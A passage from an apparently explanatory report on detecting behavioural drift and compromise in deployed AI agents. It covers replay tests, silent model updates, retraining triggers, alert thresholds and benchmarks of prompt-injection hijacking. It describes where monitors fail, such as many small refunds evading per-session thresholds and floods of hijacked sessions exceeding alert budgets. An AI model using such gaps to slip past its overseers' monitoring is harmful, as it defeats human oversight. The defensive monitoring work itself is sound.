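If more customers ask for refunds, the adjusted share is 0.20 × 0.40, or 8%, and the drift disappears. If the agent refunds more readily, the adjusted share is 0.20 × 0.60, or 12%, and the drift remains. Both changes can also happen together. If refund tasks rise to 25% of calls and the refund rate within them rises to 48%, refunds are again 12% of calls. The adjusted share is then 0.20 × 0.48, or 9.6%, so only 1.6 points of the four-point rise remain after the adjustment.

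This calculation assumes that each type of task takes as many calls as before. Suppose every task used to take ten calls, and the agent now takes about 17 for each refund task. Refund tasks then make up 30% of calls even though customers' requests haven't changed. Reweighting by calls would wrongly attribute the increase to a change in what customers ask for. The shop should instead count the requests of each type and weight whole tasks by those counts.

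Reweighting can't show whether the requests within a task have changed. If refund claims now involve more orders each, the refund rate may rise without any change in the agent. The method also needs reliable task labels, and a new type of task has no old share to use as a weight. If a task falls from 20% of calls to 2%, each of its 50 calls in a week of 2,500 has to count ten times. The reweighted week then contains about as much information as 940 calls, and less once the shop allows for similar calls within a session.

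### Replaying fixed tasks

Another way to remove the customers' influence is to run the current agent on a fixed set of test tasks, in a test environment where refunds move no money. If the results differ from earlier runs by more than chance would explain, the agent or something it depends on has changed.

The shop can then vary one component at a time. Using recorded tool results instead of live ones removes the effect of outside services. Running the tasks with an empty memory, and then with a copy of the live memory, shows whether accumulated notes matter. The shop can also test the old instructions with the new model. But some faults arise only from a combination of changes. Anthropic found that its April instruction, combined with other prompt changes, hurt coding quality.

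Each task needs several runs. If a fault occurs in 20% of runs, five runs will miss it about a third of the time.

A replay also tests only the conditions included in it. Anthropic's internal use and tests did not at first reproduce the problems that Claude Code's users reported. According to Anthropic's explanation, quoted in Willison (2026), the March bug began only after a session had been idle for over an hour, so a test that ran each session without a break would not have triggered it. Replays will also miss an attack if the test tasks don't contain the attacker's text.

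### How often models change without notice

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 in this way, using 1,000 fixed questions, each on whether a given number was prime. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%.

The June version of GPT-4 stopped writing out its reasoning, and its average answer shrank from 638 characters to four. It called almost every number composite, and since half the numbers were, it got about half right. Answer length would have revealed the change within a few questions, without anyone checking the answers. However, Chen and colleagues compared two dated versions that developers could choose between, so they measured the effect of a new release, not an unannounced change.

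To look for unannounced changes directly, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses through which companies offer models to developers. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of different first tokens in the reply. In just over four months, they found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per monitored endpoint per year. At that rate, a four-week baseline window would have about a 6% chance of containing a suspected change.

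The rate varied by provider. The study found no changes on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, which it tracked for a combined 6.9 years. By the 3/*n* rule used earlier, that is consistent with up to about 0.43 changes per endpoint per year. No provider confirmed a suspected change. Of the four the researchers contacted, two declined to share details and two did not reply.

A cheaper method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the replies. It uses prompts for which two or more first tokens are almost equally likely. After even a slight change, the model tends to return the same one of these tokens every time, so a few requests are enough to detect the change. The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. In one case, the provider's public change log confirmed that it had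 redirected requests for one model to an entirely different model. Hourly checks would cost about $0.52 per endpoint per year.

The 2026 figures imply about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year, nearly three times the earlier rate. The two studies used different endpoints and methods, so the difference is not good evidence that changes have become more common. Both methods can detect changes too small to affect an agent's work, and neither can distinguish a new model from new hardware or software. An operator could use either method to decide when to run a full replay.

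A model can change in ways that seem to matter while keeping the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same model name, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

### Matching the date to a change log

AWS recommends showing anomalies and deployments on the same dashboard, which makes it easier to compare the drift's start date, as estimated by a CUSUM, with the dates of recent updates.

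A match is weak evidence if changes are frequent. If the shop makes two changes a week on random days, there is a 58% chance that at least one falls within any given three-day period. Overlapping changes also make the drift harder to date. The three Claude Code changes affected different groups of users at different times, and Anthropic says that together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline.

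The supplier's change log may also be incomplete. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined the public documentation of nine model providers. Eight published release notes, but these recorded new models and prices much more reliably than changes in the behaviour of existing models. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases.

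Five of the nine providers documented a way to request a fixed version of the model, which the shop should use if it can. Behaviour could still change, because a provider can alter the hidden instructions or safety filters around the model.

### Comparing with agents that did not receive the change

A comparison group can separate the effect of an update from everything else that happened at the same time. Suppose the shop gives new instructions to half of its copies of the agent and assigns customers to the two groups at random. Refunds rise from 8% to 12% of calls in the updated group and from 8% to 9% in the other. The difference between the two rises, three percentage points, is the estimated effect of the new instructions.

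*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar comparison for ordinary machine-learning models. A retrained model first receives 20% of the traffic and then all of it, while the old model stays available. If the new model does clearly worse at either stage, the program restores the old one. The comparison also delays good updates, and when a retrain was counted as no worse than one wrong prediction, removing the comparison improved the overall result on 11 of 13 data streams. Wrong refunds cost the shop money, so the shop has more reason to accept the delay.

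If the supplier changes the model for every copy at once, there is no comparison group. Groups that serve different customers are also a poor substitute for random assignment. If the shop updated only the consumer desk, a bad batch of kettles could raise refunds there but not at the business desk, which would look like an effect of the update.

### Testing an update before adopting it

With all these methods, the shop looks for the cause after the agent has drifted. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, propose testing each model update before deploying it. The operator writes a "production contract", a list of measurable requirements for its own application, and groups test prompts by the kind of harm a failure would cause. A gate holds the update for review if any group falls short. In their example of a coding assistant, at least 95% of database code must pass its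 tests, all structured data must have the right format, and no code may violate the security rules.

Separate groups of tests prevent an improvement in one area from hiding a failure in another. One group could check whether the agent issues refunds without approval, and another could check whether its replies state the correct return period. The shop can also use these requirements to decide whether changed behaviour is acceptable.

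Chishti and colleagues tried the approach by hand on seven Claude models, running each of 25 prompts three to five times. Results on structured-data tasks varied most between models, while database and authentication code stayed fairly stable. One function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one test the next day. They suggest that an unannounced infrastructure change may be the cause, but ordinary variation between runs could also explain it, and they acknowledge that the causes are hard to identify.

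They also say they chose their thresholds by intuition. A requirement of 100% is especially hard to check with so few runs. If a group has eight prompts, each run five times, 40 passes out of 40 are still consistent with a failure rate of about 7%, even if the runs are independent.

The gate also works only if the operator controls when it adopts the update. The paper is mainly concerned with silent updates, but those reach the agent before anyone can test them. For these, the shop can only run the same tests on a schedule and switch to another model if they fail. (The paper also cites Chen and colleagues' results as drift without a version change, although they compared two versions.)

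### Deciding what to do

If the drift involves payments or customer data, the shop should limit the possible damage, for example by requiring an employee to approve each refund, before it looks for the cause. It can then work through these steps.

1. Check the log. Someone compares a few traces with the actual refunds and messages. If the log is wrong, the shop repairs the logging and, where possible, corrects the affected records. The agent and the baseline stay as they are.

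2. Check whether there is enough data. If chance could easily explain the drift, or some tasks have only a handful of sessions, the shop waits. It keeps the alert open, pauses updates to that part of the baseline and sets a date to look again.

3. Reweight to the old task mix. If the drift disappears, customers are asking for different things. The shop splits the baseline by task and monitors the mix separately, so that the next rise in refund requests won't look like a change in the agent. If there are too few sessions to split, it can retrain the whole baseline once the new mix seems likely to last.

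4. If drift remains, look for the cause. The shop replays its test tasks, checks the change log and uses a comparison group if it has one.

5. Judge the new behaviour against the written rules and quality tests. If it is wrong, the shop corrects the agent, its memory or the faulty tool, and keeps the old baseline to check the repair. If it is acceptable, someone records the reason and the shop retrains the baseline.

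Retraining the baseline before step 5 would treat the agent's current behaviour as normal. In the example where the agent refunds more readily, it issues 300 refunds a week instead of 200. If the shop retrained the baseline on those weeks, PSI would fall to about zero even though the 100 extra weekly refunds continued. Correcting the agent later would then look like new drift.

Sadeghian and colleagues are similarly cautious about retraining. Their program retrains a model only if a detector has flagged drift, accuracy has fallen by a set amount, and at least 70% of the recent cases chosen for training have known correct answers. If the detector flags drift but either of the other conditions isn't met, the program alerts people and keeps the current model.

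This policy was expected to do at least as well as simpler ones everywhere, but it did not. When retraining took few resources, the policies that did best were those that retrained frequently, even on the data stream with deliberately corrupted inputs, where caution should have helped most. This is an argument against making retraining too difficult. It applies less to baselines, because the models in the study learned from known correct answers, whereas a baseline learns from whatever the agent did.

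### Choosing when to retrain

| Trigger | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Calendar, such as once a month | Predictable, and needs no drift alert | Can accept a recent fault as normal |
| Release of a new model, prompt or tool | Has a known date and version | Misses unannounced changes, and there is little data at first |
| Measured drift | Responds to changes in behaviour | Faults trigger it too, and it may miss slow drift |
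| Decline in the detector's accuracy | Tests whether the baseline still does its job | Needs reviewed sessions, which take time |

In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared three ways to trigger retraining in simple classifiers that could retrain only a limited number of times: a fixed schedule, a high error rate, and a change in the error rate detected by ADWIN. When the simulated data changed suddenly, accuracy afterwards was 70% with the schedule, 62% with the error trigger and 61% with ADWIN. When the data changed gradually, the figures were 71%, 61% and 55%. The error trigger used most of its retrains responding to random noise before the drift began, while ADWIN often failed to detect gradual drift.

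Retraining on a fixed schedule did slightly worse than both when the data alternated between two states, though the difference could be due to chance. A schedule can also fail if retraining is slow. When each retrain took 520 steps but was scheduled every 500, the program skipped every other one.

These results don't justify retraining a baseline automatically every month. Dasari's classifiers received the correct answer right after each prediction, so an unnecessary retrain mostly wasted part of the allowance, but an unnecessary retrain of the shop's baseline could hide a fault. The same difference affects Dasari's strongest finding, that the choice of trigger hardly mattered if the classifier also learned a little from every case.

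Other research also treats the choice as a matter of cost. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (2025) argues that the best schedule depends on the cost of retraining, the cost of mistakes and how well the model will perform in future. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (2026) reports that a learned policy did better than common rules, including a fixed schedule with equally frequent interventions. For a baseline, mistakes should include faults that go unnoticed because someone retrained it too soon.

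A decline in the detector's accuracy is the most direct reason to retrain, but it takes time to measure. In Sadeghian and colleagues' default set-up, about 6,400 cases pass before the correct answers arrive and both comparison stages are complete. If each session counts as one case, that takes less than three weeks at the consumer desk but about a year at the business desk. The business desk could instead regularly replay its old sessions with known faults, as it would when replacing a baseline.

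The shop can use all four triggers if most of them start a review instead of an automatic retrain. It could review each baseline monthly. When it releases a new version of the agent, it could start a candidate baseline, using replayed tasks until there are enough live sessions. A drift alert would start the five steps above. If the detector stopped flagging known faults, the shop would first check that logging still works, then retrain on reviewed sessions.

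## How should alert thresholds balance missed problems against false alarms?

The shop's monitoring program needs a threshold to decide which sessions and which changes to report. A lower threshold catches more real problems but also raises more false alarms. People usually choose alarm thresholds by hand, according to *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (2026), a paper on detecting falsified sensor data. It is better to base the threshold on how many false alarms the team can handle and how much harm a missed problem would do.

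### From a score to an alert

A detector for single sessions gives each session an anomaly score, for example by adding up how improbable each of its tool transitions was under the baseline. The score has no natural scale, so a team sets the threshold by scoring normal sessions that it held back from the baseline. If it can accept alerts on 5% of normal sessions, it picks the score that 5% of the held-back sessions exceed. A team that already has a hand-picked threshold can estimate the false alarm rate as the share of held-back sessions that score above it.

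The shop must score held-back sessions the way it scores live ones. If the program scores a live session after every call and raises an alert as soon as one score is too high, a session of 20 calls has 20 chances to cause a false alarm. The shop should then base the threshold on the highest score in each held-back session. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026), a study of robots, uses a threshold that changes during the run, chosen so that the false-alarm rate applies to whole runs.

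#### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration is a way to choose a threshold that guarantees a false-positive rate even with limited data. With *n* held-back normal sessions and a target rate α, the threshold is the *k*th-lowest score, where *k* is (1 − α)(*n* + 1) rounded up. With 999 sessions and a 5% target, that is the 950th-lowest score.

If a new normal session is equally likely to take any place when ranked with the 999 others, it has a 5% chance of being in the top 50 of the 1,000 and raising an alert. This false alarm rate holds whatever the distribution of the scores and however poor the detector, although a poor detector will miss more problems.

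*ConfGuard* (2026), which describes a monitor for agents that plan machine maintenance, notes that the method needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration runs for a target false-alarm rate of α. That is 19 runs for a rate of 5% and 999 for 0.1%. The 125 sessions that the business desk held back are too few for a target below about 0.8%.

The guarantee is also an average over all the sets of sessions an operator might have held back. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, warn that it may be too weak for someone who has only one set. With 19 held-back sessions and a 5% target, the true false-positive rate has about a 14% chance of being above 10%. With 999, it will usually be between 3.7% and 6.4%. They also offer a stricter version that holds for a chosen share of users, such as 90%, but it sometimes detects fewer problems.

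#### Why drift breaks the guarantee

The new session is equally likely to take any place in the ranking only if the sessions are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new sessions together wouldn't change their joint distribution. Independent sessions from an unchanging source are exchangeable, but calls within a session aren't, so *ConfGuard* calibrates on whole runs. Those runs must still resemble the ones in live use.

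Drift violates exchangeability. After the shop starts selling clothes, more normal sessions include refunds, so their scores rise. If 12% of normal sessions now exceed the old threshold, the false-positive rate is 12%, regardless of the rate the threshold was calibrated for. The increase is at least easy to notice, because the consumer desk would get about 300 false alerts a week instead of 125.

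Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, limit the damage by giving recent observations more weight. The false-positive rate can then exceed its target by at most

Σ *w*ᵢ*d*ᵢ / (1 + Σ *w*ᵢ)

Here *w*ᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the weight of held-back session *i*, and *d*ᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole dataset would change if that session swapped places with the new one. The bound is small if the sessions that differ most from current ones have little weight.

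Giving older sessions less weight shrinks the effective sample. If each session has 99% of the weight of the next newer one, the weights add up to at most 99, so the shop can't set a target below 1%. The weights must also be fixed in advance. If the supplier replaces the language model overnight, every held-back session comes from the old model, so no choice of weights will help the next morning.

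Another approach adjusts the threshold after every session. For a 5% target, the program could raise the threshold by 19 small steps after each alert and lower it by one step after each session without an alert. The two movements balance when 5% of sessions raise alerts. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) shows that methods like this keep the alarm rate on target under any kind of drift, but, like a rolling baseline, they adapt to slow changes, including faults. Operators who use this approach should plot the threshold, because a steady rise over several weeks is a sign of drift.

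### Recall, false positives and the ROC curve

Suppose 10 in every 1,000 sessions at the consumer desk contain a real problem. The table shows how a hypothetical detector might perform at four thresholds. Precision is the share of alerts that flag real problems.

| False-positive rate | Recall | True alerts per 1,000 sessions | False alerts per 1,000 sessions | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 95% | 9.5 | 99 | 9% |
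| 5% | 90% | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |
| 1% | 70% | 7 | 9.9 | 41% |
| 0.1% | 40% | 4 | 1 | 80% |

If the shop tightens the threshold from a 5% to a 1% false-positive rate, it avoids four-fifths of the false alerts but misses two more of the ten problems.

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against the false-positive rate for every possible threshold, showing the trade-offs a detector offers. If one detector's curve is higher than another's everywhere, it is the better detector. The AUROC used in earlier sections is the area under this curve. Joining the four points above and the two ends with straight lines gives an area of 0.96, close to the maximum of 1.

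But more than nine-tenths of that area comes from false-positive rates above 10%, where the consumer desk would get about 250 or more false alerts a week. Two detectors with the same AUROC can therefore differ greatly at the thresholds a shop would consider. The curve also doesn't depend on how common problems are, so it can't show what share of alerts will point to real problems.

### How prevalence determines precision

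Precision depends on prevalence, the share of all sessions that contain a real problem:

precision = (prevalence × recall) / (prevalence × recall + (1 − prevalence) × false-positive rate)

With a prevalence of 1%, a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, precision is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.0495), or 15%. In 1,000 sessions there are 9 true alerts and about 50 false ones. If each false alert takes half an hour, the consumer desk's team would spend about 62 hours a week on them.

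The same detector would have a precision of under 2% if one session in 1,000 contained a problem, and 95% if half of them did. Tests can therefore overstate a detector's precision if problems are more common in the test set than in real use. In the eleven evaluations of agent detectors that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or anomalies made up at least 16% of the mixed test sets. At 16%, the shop's detector would have a precision of 77%.

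People tend to overlook prevalence when they judge a detector, a mistake known as the base-rate fallacy. Axelsson applied this to computer security in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), using the example of a small site whose computers produce a million log records a day, with two intrusions that affect ten records each. Intrusions account for one record in 50,000. Even if the detector caught every intrusion, a false-positive rate of one in 100,000 would give a precision of only 66%. At one in 1,000, precision would be about 2%.

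Axelsson concluded that an intrusion detector is limited by its ability to suppress false alarms, not its ability to recognise intrusions. In published tests, several detectors had false-alarm rates 10 to 1,000 times too high by Axelsson's standard. Two methods that learned from sequences of system calls came close to meeting it, but Axelsson doubted how far those results would generalise.

The calculation depends on the unit being counted. Axelsson acknowledged that someone using a stolen account might affect far more than ten records, which would make intrusions easier to find. The support agent's sessions average four calls, so a problem that affects one call in each of 1% of sessions affects only 0.25% of calls. The shop should count sessions, since its staff will investigate sessions.

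Sommer and Paxson raised a different objection in 2010. As Abbasi and colleagues summarise it, most machine learning assumes a closed world, but anomaly-based intrusion detection does not operate in one. In a closed world, the training examples cover everything the system will meet. An agent can fail in ways nobody has recorded, so the recall column in the table applies only to problems like those the shop has tested. The shop can measure its false-positive rate from thousands of normal sessions, but it has no comparable way to measure recall for unknown faults.

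### Weighing the cost of each error

Let *p* be the probability that a session contains a real problem. If the program raises an alert, the expected cost of a false alarm is (1 − *p*) × C(false alarm). If it doesn't, the expected cost of a miss is *p* × C(miss). Raising the alert is cheaper when the first cost is smaller than the second, which means when

*p* > C(false alarm) / (C(false alarm) + C(miss))

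C(miss) is the additional loss from missing a problem instead of catching it, after the cost of investigating it.

Suppose a false alarm costs €20 of an employee's time. If a missed problem with the refund agent costs €1,000 on average, the shop should investigate any session with more than about a 2% chance of a problem (20/(20 + 1,000)). For the shop's agent that summarises internal meetings, a missed error costs €30, so the threshold rises to 40% (20/(20 + 30)).

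An anomaly score isn't a probability, so a session that scores higher than 99% of normal sessions does not have a 99% chance of being faulty. To estimate the chance that a session is faulty, the shop can count true and false alerts between neighbouring thresholds. The table shows this calculation for the detector above, assuming for simplicity that it works equally well on both agents and that problems are equally common in both.

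| Sessions with scores between | Real problems per 1,000 sessions | Normal sessions per 1,000 sessions | Chance of a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 0.1% threshold and the maximum | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| The 1% and 0.1% thresholds | 3 | 8.9 | 25% |
| The 5% and 1% thresholds | 2 | 39.6 | 5% |
| The 10% and 5% thresholds | 0.5 | 49.5 | 1% |

The refund agent should therefore use the 5% threshold and the summarising agent the 0.1% threshold. For every 1,000 sessions, missed problems and false alarms cost €1,990 for the refund agent at 5%, compared with about €3,200 at 1% and €2,480 at 10%. For the summarising agent, they cost about €200 at 0.1% and €1,020 at 5%, which is more than the €300 cost of having no detector.

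The right threshold also depends on how common problems are. If only one refund session in 1,000 contained a problem, a session flagged at the 5% threshold but not at the 1% threshold would have about a 0.5% chance of containing one, and the refund agent should move to the 1% threshold.

The costs can also vary between an agent's sessions. If a wrong refund costs the shop the amount refunded, the rule gives a threshold of 1% for a €2,000 refund and 80% for a €5 refund. A shop that used these thresholds would need a separate check on the number of small refunds, since an attacker could split a large refund into many small ones.

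The rule gives every false alarm the same weight, but the fiftieth of the day may do more harm than the first if the team has stopped reading alerts properly. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security. Studies of operators at plants such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most would stop trusting a device by the time half of its alarms were false.

### Many tests, repeated every day

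Running many drift tests also produces many false alarms. If a company monitors 50 agents with twelve features each and tests every feature daily at the 1% significance level (α), it runs 600 tests a day, and chance alone produces an average of six false alarms a day. Ba gives the chance of at least one false alarm in *K* independent tests as 1 − (1 − α)ᴷ, which is 11% for one agent's twelve features and 99.8% for all 600 tests.

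The Bonferroni correction, the simplest, divides the significance level by the number of tests. It limits the chance of even one false alarm, which is stricter than most teams need. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of alerts that are false. It uses each test's p-value, and a smaller p-value is stronger evidence of drift.

1. Sort the *K* p-values from smallest to largest.
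2. Compare the *k*-th p-value with (*k*/*K*) × the chosen false discovery rate.
3. Find the largest *k* whose p-value is within its limit, and raise alerts for that feature and all those before it.

The table shows six features of one agent and a false discovery rate of 5%.

| *k* | Feature | p-value | Limit | Within limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refund share | 0.001 | 0.0083 | Yes |
| 2 | Escalation rate | 0.008 | 0.0167 | Yes |
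| 3 | Calls per session | 0.027 | 0.0250 | No |
| 4 | Tool transitions | 0.031 | 0.0333 | Yes |
| 5 | Session duration | 0.046 | 0.0417 | No |
| 6 | Tokens | 0.640 | 0.0500 | No |

The largest *k* within its limit is 4, so the first four features raise alerts, including calls per session, even though it exceeded its own limit. Testing each feature separately at 5% would have flagged five features, and the Bonferroni correction would have flagged only two.

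If none of the company's agents had drifted, the procedure would raise false alarms on at most 5% of days. Without it, there would be an average of six false alarms a day. However, the procedure is more likely to miss isolated changes. If only one of the 600 features has drifted, its p-value normally has to be below 0.00008 instead of 0.01. If the 1% test would detect such a change 90% of the time, the procedure would detect it slightly less than half the time.

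Ba states the guarantee for independent tests, but an agent's features are related. For example, one extra refund changes the refund share, the transitions and the session length. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still works, on average, when the tests are dependent because many sessions' conformal p-values come from the same held-back sessions. Other methods can fail in this case. Fisher's test, which combines all the p-values into one result, has a false-positive rate of 20.5% instead of 5% when there are three times as many new sessions as held-back ones. The proof by Bates and colleagues doesn't cover every set of related drift tests, so the company should check its alert rate on past weeks without known changes.

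Applying the procedure to single sessions takes a lot of held-back data. With 999 held-back sessions, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001. At a false discovery rate of 10%, the consumer desk would then get no alerts in a week of 2,500 sessions unless at least 25 of them scored higher than every held-back session. With the invented detector, only about 12 would score that high.

#### Time between false alarms

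The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure corrects for many tests on one day, but the company also repeats those tests over time. If a test has a false-positive rate of α and its repeated results are independent, it gives a false alarm once every 1/α tests on average. A daily test at 1% therefore gives one about every 100 days, with a 63% chance of at least one in the first 100 days.

Even a strict level can produce too many false alarms when tests are frequent. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) uses a level of 0.1% for industrial sensor data and notes that, with a reading every ten seconds, this means a false alarm roughly every three hours. The company would need a level of about 0.27% to limit a single daily test to one false alarm a year.

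Strictly limiting false alarms over a whole run can make a detector miss most drift. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested drift detectors on streams of language-model conversations. When thresholds limited the chance of any false alarm in a run to 5%, the best detector found only 6.7% of the drifts, barely more than chance. Another test used a looser rule developed on GPT-4o mini. For one model, the rule flagged 11 of 18 dialogues with drift and 6 of 12 without. For another, it flagged 16 of 18 with drift and 3 of 12 without. The difference between the models is a reason to recalibrate after changing an agent's language model.

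### Reducing alert volume

Operators can wait before responding to an alert, rather than ignoring it or investigating it immediately. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes "waiting-time policies" for deciding when to respond to a signal, because acting on every one is costly when few users are attackers. A simple way to wait is to respond only after several windows in a row exceed the threshold.

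If weekly results are independent, a test at the 5% level produces a false alarm every 20 weeks on average. Requiring two consecutive positive results extends that to about eight years, but it also delays detection of real problems. In the earlier example, the business desk's weekly test of refunds alone detected the rise from 8% to 12% about 64% of the time, so the average wait for a detection was 1.6 weeks. Requiring two consecutive positive results would increase the wait to four weeks, and requiring three would increase it to almost eight. The shop can shorten the wait somewhat by loosening the test to the 10% level, since two independent results at that level still have only a 1% chance of both being false alarms.

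Overlapping windows weaken this remedy. If the shop tests the last seven days every day, consecutive windows share six days of data. For a test that checks for a rise in one rate and has a 1% chance of a false alarm, we calculate that a false alarm would be followed by another the next day about 46% of the time. Requiring two in a row would then remove only about half of the false alarms, instead of the 99% it would remove if the windows were independent. Even separate weeks aren't fully independent when the shop compares them with the same baseline, because any error in that baseline affects every week.

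A minimum effect size removes alerts about real but trivial changes. The shop might ignore any change in refunds smaller than one percentage point, however low the p-value. This doesn't delay alerts about large changes, but small changes can continue indefinitely without an alert. The rule also misses about half of the changes exactly at the minimum. Ba treats the lack of an alert as uninformative if the test has less than 80% power to detect the smallest change that matters.

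Grouping alerts helps when one cause triggers many of them. If the order database fails, several features can change for every agent that uses it, and the company could get dozens of alerts within an hour. The company can combine alerts that start at about the same time and involve the same tool. However, someone who finds the database failure may close the whole group and miss a hijacked agent in it. Grouping also does little to reduce the six daily false alarms caused by chance, because those will mostly involve different agents.

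AWS recommends routing anomalies by type and severity. Performance problems go to automated investigation, behavioural anomalies to human review, and security anomalies to immediate escalation. AWS warns that treating all anomalies as equally urgent causes alert fatigue, in which teams start to ignore genuine problems. Routing doesn't reduce the number of false alarms, but it keeps a slow search tool from distracting staff from a possible theft. However, staff may not know an anomaly's type at first. A gradual rise in refunds could be a harmless behavioural change or the work of an attacker, and if it is an attack, waiting for human review would delay the response. The shop could therefore route by possible damage, sending anything that involves payments to the fastest queue.

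A daily alert budget directly limits the team's workload. If the consumer desk's team can investigate ten sessions a day, the program shows them the ten highest-scoring of the day's roughly 357 sessions. With the detector above, recall on an ordinary day would be between 70% and 90%. But if an attacker hijacked 60 sessions in one day, the team would see at most ten of them, so recall would be no more than 17%. The program should therefore also count the sessions above a fixed threshold and raise a separate alert when that count jumps.

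### Tuning with few known problems

The recall figures above are invented, and a real shop might know of only a few problems when it chooses its threshold. It can get more evidence from inserted test cases, random reviews and its analysts' verdicts, but each source is biased or limited in a different way.

The shop inserts cases by creating sessions with known faults, such as double refunds, in a test environment and counting how many exceed the threshold. If the detector catches 18 out of 20, estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 68% to 99%. The estimate will probably be too high, because the team inserts faults it has already thought of and may have designed features to catch.

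Axelsson described this problem in an evaluation for the US military research agency DARPA. The evaluators inserted attacks into simulated network traffic, and detection rates fell sharply for attacks that were new to the detectors. False-alarm rates didn't rise to match, and Axelsson suspected this was because the evaluators had varied the attacks but not the normal traffic. A shop that tests its detector on new faults should therefore also test it on unfamiliar but legitimate requests.

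Reviewing a random sample of unflagged sessions avoids selection bias and can reveal faults that nobody anticipated, but it takes a lot of work. At a 5% false-positive rate and 90% recall, only about one unflagged session in 940 contains a missed problem. If reviewers read 300 and find nothing, the 3/*n* rule implies that up to 1% of unflagged sessions could still contain problems, or about 24 a week at the consumer desk. The detector catches about 22 a week, so recall could still be as low as 49%. Reviewers can also overlook faults, which makes recall look better than it is.

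The shop can find missed problems faster by reading more of the sessions just below the threshold. To estimate recall from these sessions, it must weight each one to account for its chance of selection, as in the earlier procedure for cleaning a baseline. Wang uses a related idea in Nautilus Compass, where users first label the alerts with scores near the decision boundary. Wang estimates that this cuts labelling work tenfold, but the estimate is theoretical and no user study has tested it. Labels chosen this way also provide little information about faults with low scores.

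Analysts' verdicts on alerts take no extra work to collect, because the team has to investigate the alerts anyway. They give a direct estimate of precision, but they don't cover problems that never raised an alert. If the shop adjusts its threshold using verdicts alone, it will tend to raise the threshold to reduce false alarms without seeing the problems it misses. Precision will appear to improve while recall falls. Tired analysts make this worse when they dismiss real problems as false alarms. The shop can have a second person review some dismissed alerts without seeing the first verdict. Before it raises the threshold, it should also rerun the inserted cases and check a random sample of unflagged sessions.

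## How well has behavioural monitoring worked on AI agents so far?

In published tests, some detectors that read an agent's traces catch more than 90% of faulty sessions. An operator is unlikely to get the same performance in live use, where faulty sessions are usually much rarer than in a test set and the agent's tools and tasks keep changing. Abbasi and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much these differences matter.

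They found eleven papers, published up to September 2026, that tested detectors of compromised or abnormal behaviour on agent traces. These include the four other studies in this section, though they note that their search was not systematic and may have missed some. In test sets that mixed normal and faulty sessions, between 16% and 86% of sessions were faulty, and none of the eleven evaluations varied that share. Only four reported a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. Five tested only partly on a second benchmark or source of data, for example with faulty sessions from elsewhere but no normal ones, and the other six didn't test on one at all. Only one tested its detector against attackers who adapt to it.

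Abbasi and colleagues then ran the missing tests on two public benchmarks. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic sessions from agents that handle email, banking, web browsing, coding and medical tasks. In 5,536 of them, planted text hijacks the agent. The rest are 4,000 ordinary sessions, 1,500 failed attacks and 1,500 "hard negatives" (harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks). AgentDojo contains recorded runs of real language models. After removing very short runs, the researchers had 2,294 sessions in which the attacker succeeded and 392 without an attack.

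### Rare attacks

The table shows how six detectors performed on AgentDrift. AUROC measures how well each detector ranks attacked sessions above normal ones, and the last two columns show the expected results if 2% of sessions were attacked.

| What the detector uses | AUROC | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision at 2% prevalence | Alerts per 1,000 sessions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten behavioural features, such as session length | 0.830 | 80% | 28% | 5% | 294 |
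| The same features and counts of calls to each tool | 0.879 | 77% | 19% | 8% | 203 |
| The same features and the order of calls (neural network) | 0.936 | 68% | 4.5% | 24% | 58 |
| All the words in the trace | 0.999 | 76% | 0% | 100% | 15 |
| AlignmentCheck with Llama 3.3 | 0.856 | 85% | 22% | 7% | 233 |
| AlignmentCheck with Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.817 | 87% | 31% | 5% | 324 |

Despite its AUROC of 0.879, the detector in the second row has a precision of only 0.076 at 2% prevalence, or about 12 false alerts for every true one. At the shop's consumer desk, with 2,500 sessions a week, it would catch about 39 of 50 attacked sessions and raise 470 false alerts. If each false alert takes half an hour to investigate, as assumed earlier, that is 235 hours a week, or nearly six full-time employees. If only one session in 1,000 were attacked, about one alert in 250 would be real.

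Precision also depends on what kind of normal sessions the agent handles. This detector flags 12% of ordinary sessions but 39% of hard negatives. At 2% prevalence, its precision would be 11.7% if all normal sessions were ordinary and 3.9% if all were hard negatives. A shop whose customers often make odd but legitimate requests would get many more false alerts than one with routine requests, even if attacks were equally common at both.

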